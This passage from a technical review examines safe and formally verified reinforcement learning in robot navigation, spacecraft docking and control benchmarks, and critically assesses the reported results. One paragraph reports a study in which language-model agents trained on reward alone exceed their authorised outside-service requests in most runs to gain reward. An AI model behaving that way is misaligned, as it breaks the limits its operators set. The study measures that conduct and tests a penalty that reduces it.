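The experiments covered eight algorithms on each task, with 50 runs per algorithm. Each task has a single safety requirement. Two simulated running robots must keep below a speed limit, a power network must stay within operating limits, and a wheeled robot must avoid collisions. The reward for the running robots increases with speed, so the speed limit conflicts with the task. With ordinary PPO and TRPO, restarts reduced speeding but lowered the return substantially. In the wheeled robot's navigation task, restarts raised the return for both algorithms. Collisions fell for PPO and stayed about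 the same for TRPO.

Adding restarts to the Lagrangian versions affected safety during training differently depending on the task. For the robot with the lower speed limit, the share of training steps that broke the constraint fell from 57% to 4% with PPO. For the power network, it rose from 44% to 59% with PPO and from 58% to 79% with TRPO, although all the policies met their constraints by the end of training.

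For navigation, the researchers also verified collision avoidance separately in three retrain areas. The table gives the average violation rate in each area without and with restarts:

| Algorithm | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.017% → 0.011% | 0.59% → 0.22% |
| TRPO | 0.015% → 0.014% | 0.69% → 0.67% | 0.8% → 1% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.013% → 0.006% | 0.05% → 0% | 0.1% → 0.012% |
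| Lagrangian TRPO | 0.00005% → 0.0004% | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.58% → 0.46% |

Ten of the 12 rates fall and two rise. The paper concludes that policies trained with restarts avoid collisions better, but the average rate for TRPO over the three areas rises from 0.50% to 0.56%. The rate that rises for Lagrangian TRPO increases eightfold, but violations still cover only about four millionths of the area.

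These averages come without spreads, so we can't tell whether either rise is more than chance. The researchers also chose the areas from those that ε-retrain had collected during training, so the results show how well the policies learned to handle the kinds of situations they practised, but not whether that practice made them less safe elsewhere.

### Fine-tuning in harder rooms

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*, test whether a robot learns more safely if its training starts with easy rooms. They simulate a Robotnik Kairos, another wheeled robot, and compare three ways of spending six million training steps:

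- End-to-end training spends all six million in a difficult room with narrow corridors.
- Fine-tuning spends one million in a room with two obstacles, two million in a room with a U-shaped wall, and three million in the difficult room.
- Layer freezing uses the same sequence of rooms, but permanently fixes the weights of one more hidden layer at each move to a harder room.

None of these methods uses the safety properties in training. Afterwards, ProVe scored the policies on five properties, with the following violation rates in per cent:

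| Situation and required action | End-to-end | Fine-tuning | Layer freezing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle left: go straight or right | 12.5 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Obstacle right: go straight or left | 8.8 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Obstacles left and in front: turn right | 11.4 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| Obstacles right and in front: turn left | 9.2 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Obstacles on both sides: go straight | 10.3 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
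| Average | 10.44 | 9.42 | 6.86 |

Compared with end-to-end training, fine-tuning has lower rates on four properties and a higher rate on one. Layer freezing also improves four and worsens one, but a different one. The increases, from 8.8% to 9.4% under fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 9.6% under layer freezing, are about the same size as the spread for each method. The improvement from 11.4% to 8.5% when obstacles are on the left and in front is many times larger than the spread.

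So fine-tuning didn't move all the properties in the same direction, but there is little evidence of real damage. The paper compares only the end results of two training routes. It gives no violation rates for the fine-tuned policies before they entered the difficult room, so its results don't show whether the last stage broke anything the policies had learned earlier. The researchers suspect that it did, and that freezing layers helped preserve earlier knowledge.

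The collision results support layer freezing. Across the difficult room and five unseen rooms, policies trained with frozen layers had about ten fewer collisions per 100 runs than end-to-end policies, partly because they took longer routes around obstacles. Fine-tuned policies had about one more collision per 100 runs than end-to-end policies, even though their average violation rate was lower.

The properties may contradict each other. In a dead end, one requires the robot to turn right, another to turn left, and a third to go straight. The paper defines only one region in full. That region limits ten laser readings on the left and leaves the others free. If the other regions follow the same pattern, no policy can satisfy all the properties.

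This contradiction would barely affect the violation rates, because the chance that ten free readings are all near (below 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1) is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Incompatible properties could therefore have violation rates of almost zero, even if the robot worked in a building full of dead ends.

### Giving each rule its own penalty

The violation penalty combines several properties into one number. In their work on scenario-based programming, Corsi and colleagues keep the rules separate. This style of programming describes a system as a set of small programs, each of which can request or block certain events. Their TurtleBot3 policies already reached the target without colliding in about 95% of runs, but they sometimes wasted time and energy. The researchers wrote three rules to prevent this:

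- After turning one way, do not turn the other way before moving forward.
- Do not turn more than 180° in the same direction.
- If the target is straight ahead and the path is clear, do not turn.

Every time the policy chooses an action that a rule blocks, that rule's cost rises by 1. Training then maximises

J − Σ λₖ(Cₖ − dₖ),

where J is the expected return, Cₖ is the expected number of times the policy breaks rule k in a run, and dₖ is the limit for that rule. The algorithm raises λₖ while Cₖ is above its limit and lowers it when Cₖ is below. With separate limits, a big improvement on one rule can't make up for too many violations of another. Corsi and colleagues found that this kind of training tends to reduce costs at the expense of the task, so they added a multiplier on the reward and other changes to counteract this.

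These rules can still conflict with collision avoidance. After a long series of left turns, one rule blocks a further left turn and another blocks a right turn. The robot can then only move forward, even if there is an obstacle in front of it. It might have avoided this by turning right at the start, so the rules can be compatible over a whole run and still leave no safe action at a particular moment. Drones in a leaky corner face the same problem.

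The policy also has no direct information about the past turns that two of the rules depend on. Its nine inputs are seven laser readings and the target's distance and direction, so they don't show which way the robot last turned or how many turns it has made. The inputs can therefore be identical at two moments when the rules allow different actions. Adding recent actions to the inputs would remove this difficulty but make the policy harder to verify.

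Corsi and colleagues report that the rules greatly improved both safety and performance. They also verified a set of predefined safety properties after training. This check matters because a rule against wasteful turning could lead a policy to drive forward at the wrong time.

### Tests on physical robots

Most of the physical evidence in these studies is demonstrations. Marchesini and colleagues provide a video of their policies controlling a TurtleBot3, but no collision counts or violation rates from those runs. The CROP study also uses video to compare its method with the hand-written rules in several difficult situations. Corsi and colleagues tested their scenario-based method on the robot as well as in simulation. The curriculum-learning study used only simulation and left physical tests to future work.

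To test ε-retrain on a physical robot, the researchers used verification to choose the safest policy trained with TRPO alone and the safest trained with TRPO and restarts. They placed the robot in several difficult situations, some with part of its laser sensor covered. The policy trained with restarts took longer, safer routes, while the other drove straight ahead and collided. The paper doesn't give the number of trials. Because the researchers tested only one policy from each method, the difference could also come from the particular policies chosen.

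Amir and colleagues confirmed misbehaviour on a physical robot, which shows that faults flagged by their verifier were real. A few successful runs would be much weaker evidence that a policy has no faults. In one of their simulations, a robot keeps turning right and left forever, but adding an obstacle 30° to its left changes the input enough for it to escape and reach the target. A successful run with the extra obstacle would therefore give no hint of the fault that appears without it.

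He and colleagues counted collisions on a physical robot, but they didn't compare separate properties before and after retraining. To do that on a robot, researchers would have to record whether each collision happened in front, on the left or on the right. If retraining raised the share of runs with a front collision from 2% to 4%, they would need about 1,100 runs with each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

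## Spacecraft docking and control benchmarks: redesigning the reward so that a proof succeeds

In most of the wheeled-robot studies, researchers changed the training first and then verified the resulting policies. Researchers can also start from a proof method and change the training until the proof succeeds. Two papers on spacecraft docking do this largely by hand. A training framework called Reintrainer automates part of the work by using a verifier's results to set the size of a penalty.

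### The docking task

The task comes from a 2022 set of aerospace benchmarks, and researchers have also used it to test repair methods. One spacecraft, the chief, stays at the origin of a plane. The policy steers a second one, the 12-kilogram deputy, with thrusters that push with up to one newton along each axis. There are two requirements:

- The speed limit is a safety property. The deputy's speed in metres per second must never exceed 0.2 + 2nr, where r is its distance from the chief in metres and n is 0.001027.
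- Arrival is a liveness property. The deputy must eventually come within half a metre of the chief.

The limit is about 0.51 metres per second at 150 metres and 0.21 at five metres.

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) used the verifier Marabou, which can handle linear constraints, maximums and absolute values but not the square roots in the speed limit. They therefore replaced the limit with a very slightly stricter one made of straight pieces. They also replaced the docking circle with a square inside it, 0.7 metres on a side. A proof for the stricter versions also covers the originals.

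### k-induction

Docking takes about 50 steps in simulation, so a verifier following the policy from start to finish would have to link about 50 copies of the network, which is too slow. k-induction needs only k copies because it checks stretches of k steps, which can begin at any state in a region. If a statement holds for every such stretch, it holds however long the run lasts.

To prove arrival this way, the researchers needed a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever. Distance to the chief is the obvious choice, but the deputy sometimes moves away before turning back. They therefore checked a weaker progress property. Let d be the distance |x| + |y| and v the speed |vₓ| + |vᵧ|, where vₓ and vᵧ are the velocities along the two axes. After k steps, at least one of these must be true:

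- dₖ < d₀ − ε
- vₖ < v₀ − ε

Here ε is a small positive number. Suppose ε is 0.01, v starts at 0.4, and the deputy never gets closer to the chief. Then v has to keep falling by more than 0.01 each time, and after 40 falls it would be below zero. That is impossible, so the deputy must move closer at some point.

The progress property is still much weaker than a guarantee of arrival. A deputy could satisfy it while swinging back and forth past the chief forever, because its speed falls on the way out and its distance from the chief falls on the way back. Ruling this out would require a proof that a deputy moving towards the chief always gets closer by some minimum amount, which Mandal and colleagues leave to future work.

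### Changing the controller to suit the proof

The researchers first tried to verify the benchmark's original controller. The checks were slow, and in many regions Marabou found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one, the deputy starts almost at rest about 0.74 metres from the chief, moves steadily away, and turns round only after many steps. This is a roundabout route, not a failure to dock, but it breaks the progress property when k is small. They responded with four kinds of change:

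- They cut the starting distance in training from 150 metres to five, and the docking radius in training from 0.5 metres to 0.25.
- They reduced each of the two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, and replaced the smooth tanh function in each neuron with max(0, …), which Marabou supports.
- They removed the deputy's speed and its current speed limit from the observations, leaving its position and velocity along each axis.
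- They based the distance reward on Manhattan distance, |x| + |y|, in place of straight-line distance.

The last change replaced straight-line distance with Manhattan distance in the reward, so that the reward matched the progress property. If the deputy moves from (5, 0) to (4.9, 0.2), its straight-line distance falls from 5 to about 4.90, which was progress under the old reward, but its Manhattan distance rises from 5 to 5.1, so the move is a step away under the new one. The researchers had first tried polar coordinates, where straight-line distance is a single variable, but the equations of motion became too complicated for their tools.

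The new distance reward at each step is the change in

2 · 2^(−d/5) + 2 · 2^(−d/0.5).

This score is about 1.0 at a distance of five metres, 2.9 at half a metre and 4 at the chief. The deputy therefore earns more than a third of the distance reward for the whole approach in the last half metre, which encourages it to finish docking. The designers kept the benchmark's other rewards and penalties, including those for breaking the speed limit and using thrust.

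From the starting point of the earlier counterexample, the retrained deputy flies almost straight to the chief. Marabou proved the progress property for positions up to 25 metres from the chief and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second, both measured along each axis. The researchers had to divide this region into 71 pieces. The largest k was 12, and the median was 3. Pieces near the chief were the hardest.

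Even the argument that the deputy must move closer at some point holds only if the deputy stays inside the verified region. The deputy could leave by drifting too far or moving too fast, and the paper doesn't prove that it won't.

### A certificate for speed and arrival together

In a companion paper, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, prove both requirements. A Lyapunov barrier certificate is a function V that gives every state a number, somewhat like a level of energy. It has to meet three conditions, with α larger than β:

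- V is at most β at every starting state.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, V falls by at least ε in the next step.

A run begins with V at or below β. V keeps falling until the deputy reaches the goal, so it never rises to α and the deputy never enters an unsafe state. V also has a lower bound, so it can't fall forever, and the deputy must reach the goal. The unsafe states include every state that breaks the speed limit, so the same certificate covers safety and arrival.

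The proof guarantees arrival but gives no useful bound on how long it takes, because the researchers set ε to 10⁻⁷, which allows up to ten million steps for V to fall by 1.

V is a small neural network. The researchers start with a policy trained by PPO on the redesigned task, then train the policy and V together until neither violates the conditions at any of the training points. Marabou then searches the whole region for counterexamples. If it finds one, the researchers add nearby points to the training data and repeat the process. This stage also redesigns the reward in a sense, because its objective measures only violations of the certificate's conditions.

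With plain certificates, only one of five training attempts succeeded within 12 hours for starting positions up to one metre away along each axis, and none succeeded for larger regions. The researchers then fixed V at a low value throughout the goal and at a high value in every unsafe state, so the network had less to learn. With this change, all five attempts succeeded for starting positions up to two metres away, and two of five succeeded up to three metres.

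To cover starting positions farther away, they chained controllers together. The first controller covers a small area around the chief. Each later one only has to bring the deputy from a larger area into states that the previous certificate covers. With five controllers, they proved both requirements for starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis. The fastest attempt took 5.7 hours.

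| | k-induction | Certificates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting position, each axis | up to 25 m | up to 11 m |
| Starting velocity, each axis | up to 0.2 m/s | zero |
| Speed limit | no result | proved |
| Arrival | some movement towards the chief | proved |
| Controllers | one | chain of five |

The certificates show that the two requirements are compatible in that region, at least in the simplified model of orbital motion. The region is small, covering less than 1% of the area within 150 metres of the chief, the starting distance in the original benchmark. The speed limit also hardly varies across the region, rising with distance from 0.20 metres per second beside the chief to 0.23 in a corner.

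### Did the redesign make speeding worse?

Several of the changes that helped prove progress could have made the speed limit harder to respect. The policy no longer receives its speed or the limit as inputs, although it could in principle compute both from its position and velocity. It also has far fewer neurons for computing them. Neither paper reports speed violations for both the original and redesigned controllers, so the overall effect of the redesign on speed violations is unknown.

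There is some evidence about the size of the network. Before training any certificates, Mandal and colleagues trained controllers of several sizes with PPO and ran 4,000 simulations for each size, starting at rest up to ten metres away along each axis. These are the results for networks with two hidden layers:

| Neurons per layer | Runs within the speed limit | Runs that docked | Average steps to dock |
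| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

The smallest network kept to the speed limit but rarely docked. The network with 64 neurons per layer kept to the limit and docked in every run. The researchers chose 20 neurons per layer for the proofs. The table doesn't include that size, but the networks with 16 and 32, the sizes on either side, broke the limit in most runs. Making the network small enough to verify may therefore have made it less safe before certificate training. The difference could also be chance, because the table appears to include only one trained network of each size and the safety results don't follow a steady trend.

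Certificate training then produced controllers that provably never break the limit in the region the certificate covers, so any safety lost at the PPO stage was repairable. Each certificate needed between one and ten rounds of counterexamples, but the paper doesn't report which condition failed in each round, so we can't tell whether correcting a failure to arrive ever made a controller break the speed limit during training. No final controller could still have that problem, because the researchers accepted a controller only when the verifier could find no violation of any condition.

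It is also unclear whether the redesign worsened task performance, because neither paper compares the final certified controllers' docking time or fuel use with values from before the changes.

### Letting the verifier set the penalty

The docking researchers looked at failed trajectories and decided what to change. Reintrainer, described in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024), automates some of these decisions. It trains a policy for several epochs, verifies it, recalculates the penalty if a property fails, and trains again. It stops once the properties hold and training has converged.

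Unlike the sampled violation penalty for wheeled robots, Reintrainer's penalty depends on how deep the agent was inside a property's region when it broke the property. In Mountain Car, a standard task, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The property forbids the car from accelerating left when its position is between −0.60 and −0.40 and its rightward velocity is between 0.03 and 0.07.

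For position, the distance score is 0 at either edge of the region and 1 in the middle. For velocity, it rises from 0 at 0.03 to 1 at 0.07, because 0.07 is the car's top speed and it can't leave the region by going faster. Reintrainer combines the scores as

D = √(Σ ρⱼdⱼ²) / Σ ρⱼ,

where dⱼ is the score for input j and ρⱼ is its weight. An input gets more weight if a small change in it, starting from the region's edge, can change the network's output a lot. These weights also determine where the middle lies.

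Suppose both weights are 1 and the car wrongly accelerates left at a velocity of 0.05. At position −0.50, the scores are 1 and 0.5, so D is 0.56. At −0.41, they are 0.1 and 0.5, so D is 0.25. The second violation gets less than half the penalty of the first because a small change in position would take the car out of the region.

This makes the penalty for violations near a corner of the region very small, even though a single violation makes the property fail. The corridor robot had the same problem when its penalty became almost flat near the safe setting. If a property still fails when few violations occur in training, Reintrainer adds some generated counterexamples to the training data.

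Reintrainer also uses the verifier's results to scale the whole penalty. Suppose a property requires the network's output to be above 0. If the policy fails, Reintrainer tries looser versions until it finds the strictest one that the policy satisfies. If that version is "above −5", the gap is 5. One version of the method multiplies the penalty by 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), so the penalty gets lighter as the policy comes closer to satisfying the property. The multiplier is 0.99 for a gap of 5, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.5 for a gap of zero.

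### Tracing a failure back to earlier steps

Some failures result from a mistake several steps earlier. For properties that span several steps, Reintrainer therefore works backwards through a run and adjusts the earlier rewards as well. If Fₜ is the original adjustment at step t, then for a property about avoiding something, the final adjustment is

F̃ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁/λ + μF̃ₜ₊₁.

Because of the middle term, a step is penalised mainly for making things worse than they already were. The last term passes part of a later penalty back to the step before it. For example, if λ is 1, μ is 0.5, and a three-step run goes wrong only at the end, original adjustments of 0, 0 and −1 become −0.25, −0.5 and −1. For a property about reaching a destination, a similar formula compares each step with the one after it.

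Yang and colleagues argue that these adjustments don't change which policies are optimal. They rely on a known result that adding γψ(s′) − ψ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, where ψ gives each state a number, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. But if Reintrainer's adjustments had exactly this form, they couldn't help in a task whose optimal policies all break the property, because those policies would still be optimal.

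The adjustments have this form only approximately. Their sign depends on whether the action breaks the property, not just on the state, and properties about single decisions don't use the backward calculation. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that Reintrainer preserves performance, so experiments have to test whether it does.

### Trainify and the benchmark results

The main baseline in those experiments is Trainify, a 2022 framework that groups similar states into boxes, called abstract states, and gives the network the box instead of the exact state. The policy therefore takes the same action everywhere in a box, so the verifier has a limited number of decisions to check. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Trainify splits the boxes involved into smaller ones, retrains the policy and verifies it again.

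Splitting a box allows the policy to act differently in its two halves. It doesn't by itself give the policy a reason to avoid the unsafe action, and Yang and colleagues blame this for Trainify's failures in their tests. They compared the two frameworks with ordinary training on six tasks, checking one property per task. Each cell below gives the average return over 100 runs and whether the property holds:

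| Task | Property | Ordinary training | Trainify | Reintrainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain Car | Moving right fast in the valley: do not accelerate left | −103.8, fails | −103.8, fails | −101.9, holds |
| CartPole | Near the left edge, cart moving right, pole tilting right: push right | 500, fails | 500, fails | 500, holds |
| Pendulum | Nearly upright: do not apply a large torque | −142.9, holds | −328.9, holds | −132.9, holds |
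| B1 | Eventually reach the target | −122.0, holds | −122.0, holds | −119.1, holds |
| B2 | Eventually reach the target | −20.9, holds | −23.7, holds | −20.8, holds |
| Tora, smaller network | Stay in the safe region | −50, fails | −50, fails | −50, holds |
| Tora, larger network | Stay in the safe region | −50, fails | −50, fails | −50, holds |

(B1 and B2 are small nonlinear control problems. In Tora, the policy has to steady a cart attached to a wall by a spring.)

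Policies trained with Reintrainer satisfy the property in all seven cases, including four where ordinary training fails, and their average return is never lower. This is good evidence that a policy can be made to satisfy a single property without losing much performance. The properties for the first three tasks concern single decisions, while those for the other three concern whole runs, but only from a small set of starting states.

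The paper's claim that Reintrainer significantly outperforms the other methods in every case is too strong. CartPole and Tora are exact ties. Against ordinary training, the differences on Mountain Car, Pendulum and B2 are small compared with the variation between runs. Only B1 shows a clear improvement, and the comparison doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the policies again.

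A separate Pendulum experiment repeated the training 20 times for each kind of penalty. The average return was −146.5 with ordinary training, −153.7 with a fixed penalty for every violation, and −144.8 with Reintrainer's full method. If the published spreads are standard deviations, chance could easily explain the difference between Reintrainer and ordinary training, but not the fixed penalty's lower return. Ordinary training already satisfied the Pendulum property in the main comparison, so a badly sized penalty can reduce performance even when there may be little safety to gain.

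Trainify gets the same verdict as ordinary training in all seven cases. Its Pendulum return is far lower, and a second version that uses ordinary training's settings has a slightly lower return still. But these results come from a competing group. Trainify is supposed to keep training until its properties hold, so some failures might reflect differences in how the two groups wrote or checked the properties.

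Reintrainer's policies also broke the properties more often during training in several tasks. On Pendulum there were 400 violations, compared with 68 under ordinary training, partly because Reintrainer trained for more than three times as many steps. On B1 there were 256 violations with Reintrainer and 160 under ordinary training, in the same number of steps. If the training takes place on a physical machine, each violation could cause damage.

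The experiments can't show whether Reintrainer sacrifices one property for another, because they check only one property per task. For example, the CartPole property requires a push to the right in certain states near the left edge. Training for it might also make the policy push right too often near the right edge, as happened with the corridor robot. Nobody checked the mirror-image property. Reintrainer can handle several properties by adding up their weighted adjustments, but this sum has the same weakness as a sum of violation rates.

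### A penalty for language-model agents

Similar penalties can work for language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that an agent can complete within the rules, but where breaking the rules earns more reward than any permitted strategy. In one, the agent can get more work done by exceeding its authorised number of requests to an outside service. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, and subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the record of a run contained a violation. In the outside-service task, the share of runs with a violation fell from 27.1% for the starting model to 8.3%, whereas training on the task reward alone raised it to 75.0%. When the agent had permission to make more requests, the penalised model also did more authorised work than the starting model, with a work score of 0.965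 compared with 0.834, though slightly less than the model trained on reward alone, which scored 0.999. The violation percentages come from checks on 48 runs per model and are not proofs over all inputs. The penalised model had no violations that earned more than the best permitted strategy, but with 48 independent runs, a true rate of up to about 6% would still be consistent with that result.

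## CartPole and Mountain Car: retraining from the verifier's counterexamples

Reintrainer uses a verifier's results to set the size of a penalty. A designer can also use those results to choose where training episodes start, so that the policy practises in situations where its proof failed. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on CartPole and on a version of Mountain Car in which the policy also chooses how hard to accelerate.

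### From a failed proof to new starting states

The policies are decision trees. Each tree applies up to seven threshold tests to a state, such as whether the pole's angle is below a certain value, and the results lead to a leaf that gives the action. The states that reach the same leaf form a box, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in it. This makes closed-loop verification easier than for a neural network.

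VESPA starts with a tree trained by PPO and repeats four steps:

1. The verifier takes the set of all possible starting states, cuts it along the tree's thresholds, and moves each piece forward by one step using that piece's action. It does the same with the resulting sets, for up to 200 steps. In CartPole it stops at the first step where a set may leave the safe region.
2. It takes the part of each set that breaks the property and works backwards through the recorded actions. In CartPole it goes back ten steps, to states from which the policy may still have time to recover.
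3. PPO trains the tree for another 100,000 steps. Half of the episodes start in these earlier regions and the other half start as usual.
4. The verifier checks the new tree, and an acceptance rule determines whether it replaces the old one.

For example, suppose a tree moves a robot 0.1 to the right when its position is below 0.4, and 0.1 to the left otherwise. If the robot can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the verifier splits this range at 0.4 and shifts each piece separately. The lower piece moves to 0.4–0.5 and the upper piece to 0.3–0.4.

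As in other closed-loop checks, a counterexample can be a false alarm, but this was rare in Mountain Car. The researchers simulated runs from the starting regions that had no proof and found a real failure in 98.6% of those regions.

The counterexample regions cover only a small part of what the policy has to handle. If every episode started there, an update could change leaves that the policy also uses in episodes with ordinary starts, and training would do little to correct the damage. König and colleagues start half of the episodes from the usual states to prevent this kind of forgetting, much as ε-retrain does. They didn't test counterexample starts alone, so their results don't show how much forgetting the usual starts prevent.

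The control group goes through the same loop, with the same seeds, verifier and acceptance rule, but all its episodes start as usual. Any systematic difference between the groups should therefore come from the counterexample starts. During fine-tuning in CartPole, both groups also lose 100 points of reward for reaching an unsafe state, a penalty the original training didn't have.

These are the average results over 48 runs per group in CartPole and 60 in Mountain Car:

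| Measure | Before | Counterexample starts | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole: verified safe steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain Car: share of starting regions with a proof | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Mountain Car: runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain Car: return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

### CartPole: longer proofs and shorter runs

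Counterexample starts clearly sped up progress on the proofs. After two rounds of fine-tuning, policies were provably safe for an average of at least 85.1 steps, which took the control group ten rounds to reach. But the control group's final gain was still about three quarters as large, so much of the improvement comes from fine-tuning with the penalty and keeping only candidates that verify at least as well. The exact share is uncertain because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 counterexample runs and 26 of the control runs, making many of the final scores lower bounds. No policy was proved safe for all 200 steps.

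Some of the gain may also come from policies becoming easier to verify rather than safer. The researchers split the starting states behind the first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box verified beyond the step where the original proof had failed, with the same policy.

The fall in return is more worrying here than in most tasks, because a CartPole policy loses return only by breaking a safety limit. It earns one point for each step, up to 500, until the pole falls too far or the cart leaves the track. At a mean return of 423, test episodes ended 77 steps early on average. Fine-tuning lengthened the proofs for the early part of a run but made violations more common over the full 500 steps.

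König and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning episodes end at step 200, whereas the return counts up to 500 steps. This is plausible. A cart that drifts outwards by 0.006 per step is halfway to the edge of the track at step 200, so it receives no penalty in fine-tuning, but it leaves the track at step 400. However, the control group also trained on episodes that end at step 200, so the limit could explain why both groups lost return, but it doesn't by itself explain why the counterexample group lost 54 points more.

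Part of that difference may arise because more of the counterexample runs ended early, and a run can't recover its return after it ends. After four rounds, the mean return was 462 in the control group and 439 in the counterexample group, a gap of only 23 points. By then, the verifier's memory limit had ended 34 of the counterexample runs but only 15 of the control runs. The control group's mean then recovered to 477, while the counterexample group's fell to 423.

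The median return is 492 for the counterexample group and 500 for the control, a much smaller gap than between the means. At least half of the counterexample runs therefore kept almost the full return, and the other half must average about 350 for the overall mean to be 423. Longer proofs don't always lower the return, so a designer could avoid much of the loss by also rejecting candidates whose return falls. The difference between the means is about three times its standard error if the runs are independent, but the runs come from only 12 pretraining seeds.

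A high return doesn't guarantee safety either. In a separate test, König and colleagues ran the verifier on six trees with returns of at least 490 and did not get a proof of safety over 200 steps for any of them. One tree broke a limit within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of finding such a failure.

### Two limits in one score

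In CartPole, the pole must stay within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. VESPA combines these two safety limits into one safe region and counts the steps until any set of states may leave it. This count can't show whether compliance with one limit improved at the expense of the other.

Suppose the earliest possible violations under the original policy are at step 60 for the pole limit and step 150 for the cart limit. After fine-tuning, they are at step 90 for the pole and step 95 for the cart. The number of verified steps rises from 59 to 89, even though the policy could now break the cart limit 55 steps sooner.

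The lost return could reflect such a trade. If most of it came from carts drifting off the track, the policy got worse at keeping the cart within its limit late in the run, while the proofs improved early on. The paper doesn't report which limit ended the episodes. The verifier could score the limits separately by recording which one each set crosses, but it would have to continue past the first violation to find when the second limit fails.

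In Mountain Car, the property requires the car to reach the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. This liveness property is also the task itself. The reward favours reaching the goal quickly, so it is unsurprising that the return rose along with the share of starting regions where the property was proved. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can repair task failures, but it includes no separate safety property that the repair could have damaged.

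The advantage of counterexample starts is also less certain here. Both groups produced a complete proof in 42 of the 60 pairs of runs. In another 15 pairs only one group did, and in 11 of those it was the counterexample group. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

### Accepting a new policy only if nothing gets worse

VESPA's acceptance rule prevents the verified score from falling. In CartPole, a candidate replaces the current policy only if it has at least as many verified safe steps. In Mountain Car, it must have either a complete proof or proofs for a larger share of the starting regions. If a candidate fails, the researchers discard it and fine-tune the current policy again with a different seed. The decision does not depend on the return, which is why the return could fall so far in CartPole.

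The Mountain Car rule also allows individual starting regions to lose their proofs. A candidate that gains proofs for 10% of the regions and loses them for another 5% passes. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) rule this out by requiring every region that had a proof to keep it. Their method randomly changes the network's weights. It usually keeps changes that improve a score, but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The score measures how far a run is from failing, with a barrier that protects the regions that already succeed. It can therefore show that a satisfied requirement is getting close to being broken, unlike a penalty that starts only after a failure.

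The method repaired 23.5% of the failed regions on a neural network policy for Mountain Car and 81.4% on a simulated underwater vehicle. No region lost its proof in either task. None of the methods Lu and colleagues compared it with, including further reinforcement learning and supervised training, preserved all the existing proofs while repairing new failures. This is direct evidence that repairs can damage behaviour that was provably correct. But the lost proofs were for the same requirement from different starting states, so they don't show how often repairing one property breaks another.

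A designer could extend the rule to several properties by giving each its own score, such as its verified steps or violation rate, and accepting a candidate only if no score got worse and at least one improved. The designer could also include the return as a score. No measured property would then get worse from one accepted policy to the next, whatever happened during training.

But such a rule could reject most candidates. If a candidate has a 20% chance of worsening each of ten properties, and these chances are independent, only 11% of candidates pass. Checking more properties also takes longer. One CartPole check took a median of three minutes, so ten separate checks of that length would take half an hour per candidate. The rule can also block progress if the policy must get temporarily worse before it can improve. Allowing small losses would help, but they could add up over many rounds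 unless the designer also compared each candidate with the original policy.

### A statistical version of the rule

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, already apply a rule of this kind to several safety requirements at once, using statistics instead of proofs. Their cart-pole example separates the two limits that VESPA combines, which are that the pole must not fall and the cart must not leave the track. It also requires that the pole not hit an obstacle hanging above it. These requirements conflict with the task, because the cart has to tilt the pole to get it under the obstacle and may then be unable to stop it from falling.

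Each requirement has its own cost, which counts violations over a run and gives later ones less weight. Berducci and Grosu estimate a candidate's costs from runs of the old policy, giving more weight to runs that the candidate would be more likely to produce. They calculate an upper confidence bound for each cost and accept the candidate only if each bound is at or below the old policy's estimated cost for that requirement. To keep the total risk of a wrong decision at δ, they allow each of the k tests a risk of δ/k. With three requirements and a δ of 5%, each test has a risk of about 1.7%.

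The guarantee applies to one update at a time. If each update carries the full 5% risk independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 updates makes some cost worse. The proof also assumes that the old policy's estimated cost is exact, so a worse policy could pass if that estimate is too high.

A more serious problem arises when the old policy is already very safe. The method multiplies each run's weight by its observed cost. If none of the old policy's test runs contains a violation, the estimated cost and its upper bound are both zero for every candidate, even one that would soon crash. The test therefore provides the least protection for properties that held before the update. A verifier doesn't have this weakness, because it checks the new policy on states that the old one never visited.

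The experiments included a simpler cart-pole task with two learning rates, which control the size of each update. At the lower rate, both the cautious method and ordinary policy-gradient training improved the return and reduced the cost, and ordinary training was faster. At a rate ten times higher, the cost fluctuated widely under ordinary training but fell fairly steadily under the cautious method. The results cover five runs per setting. They report only a single cost, so they don't show whether the separate requirements improved together.

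### Limiting the update in advance

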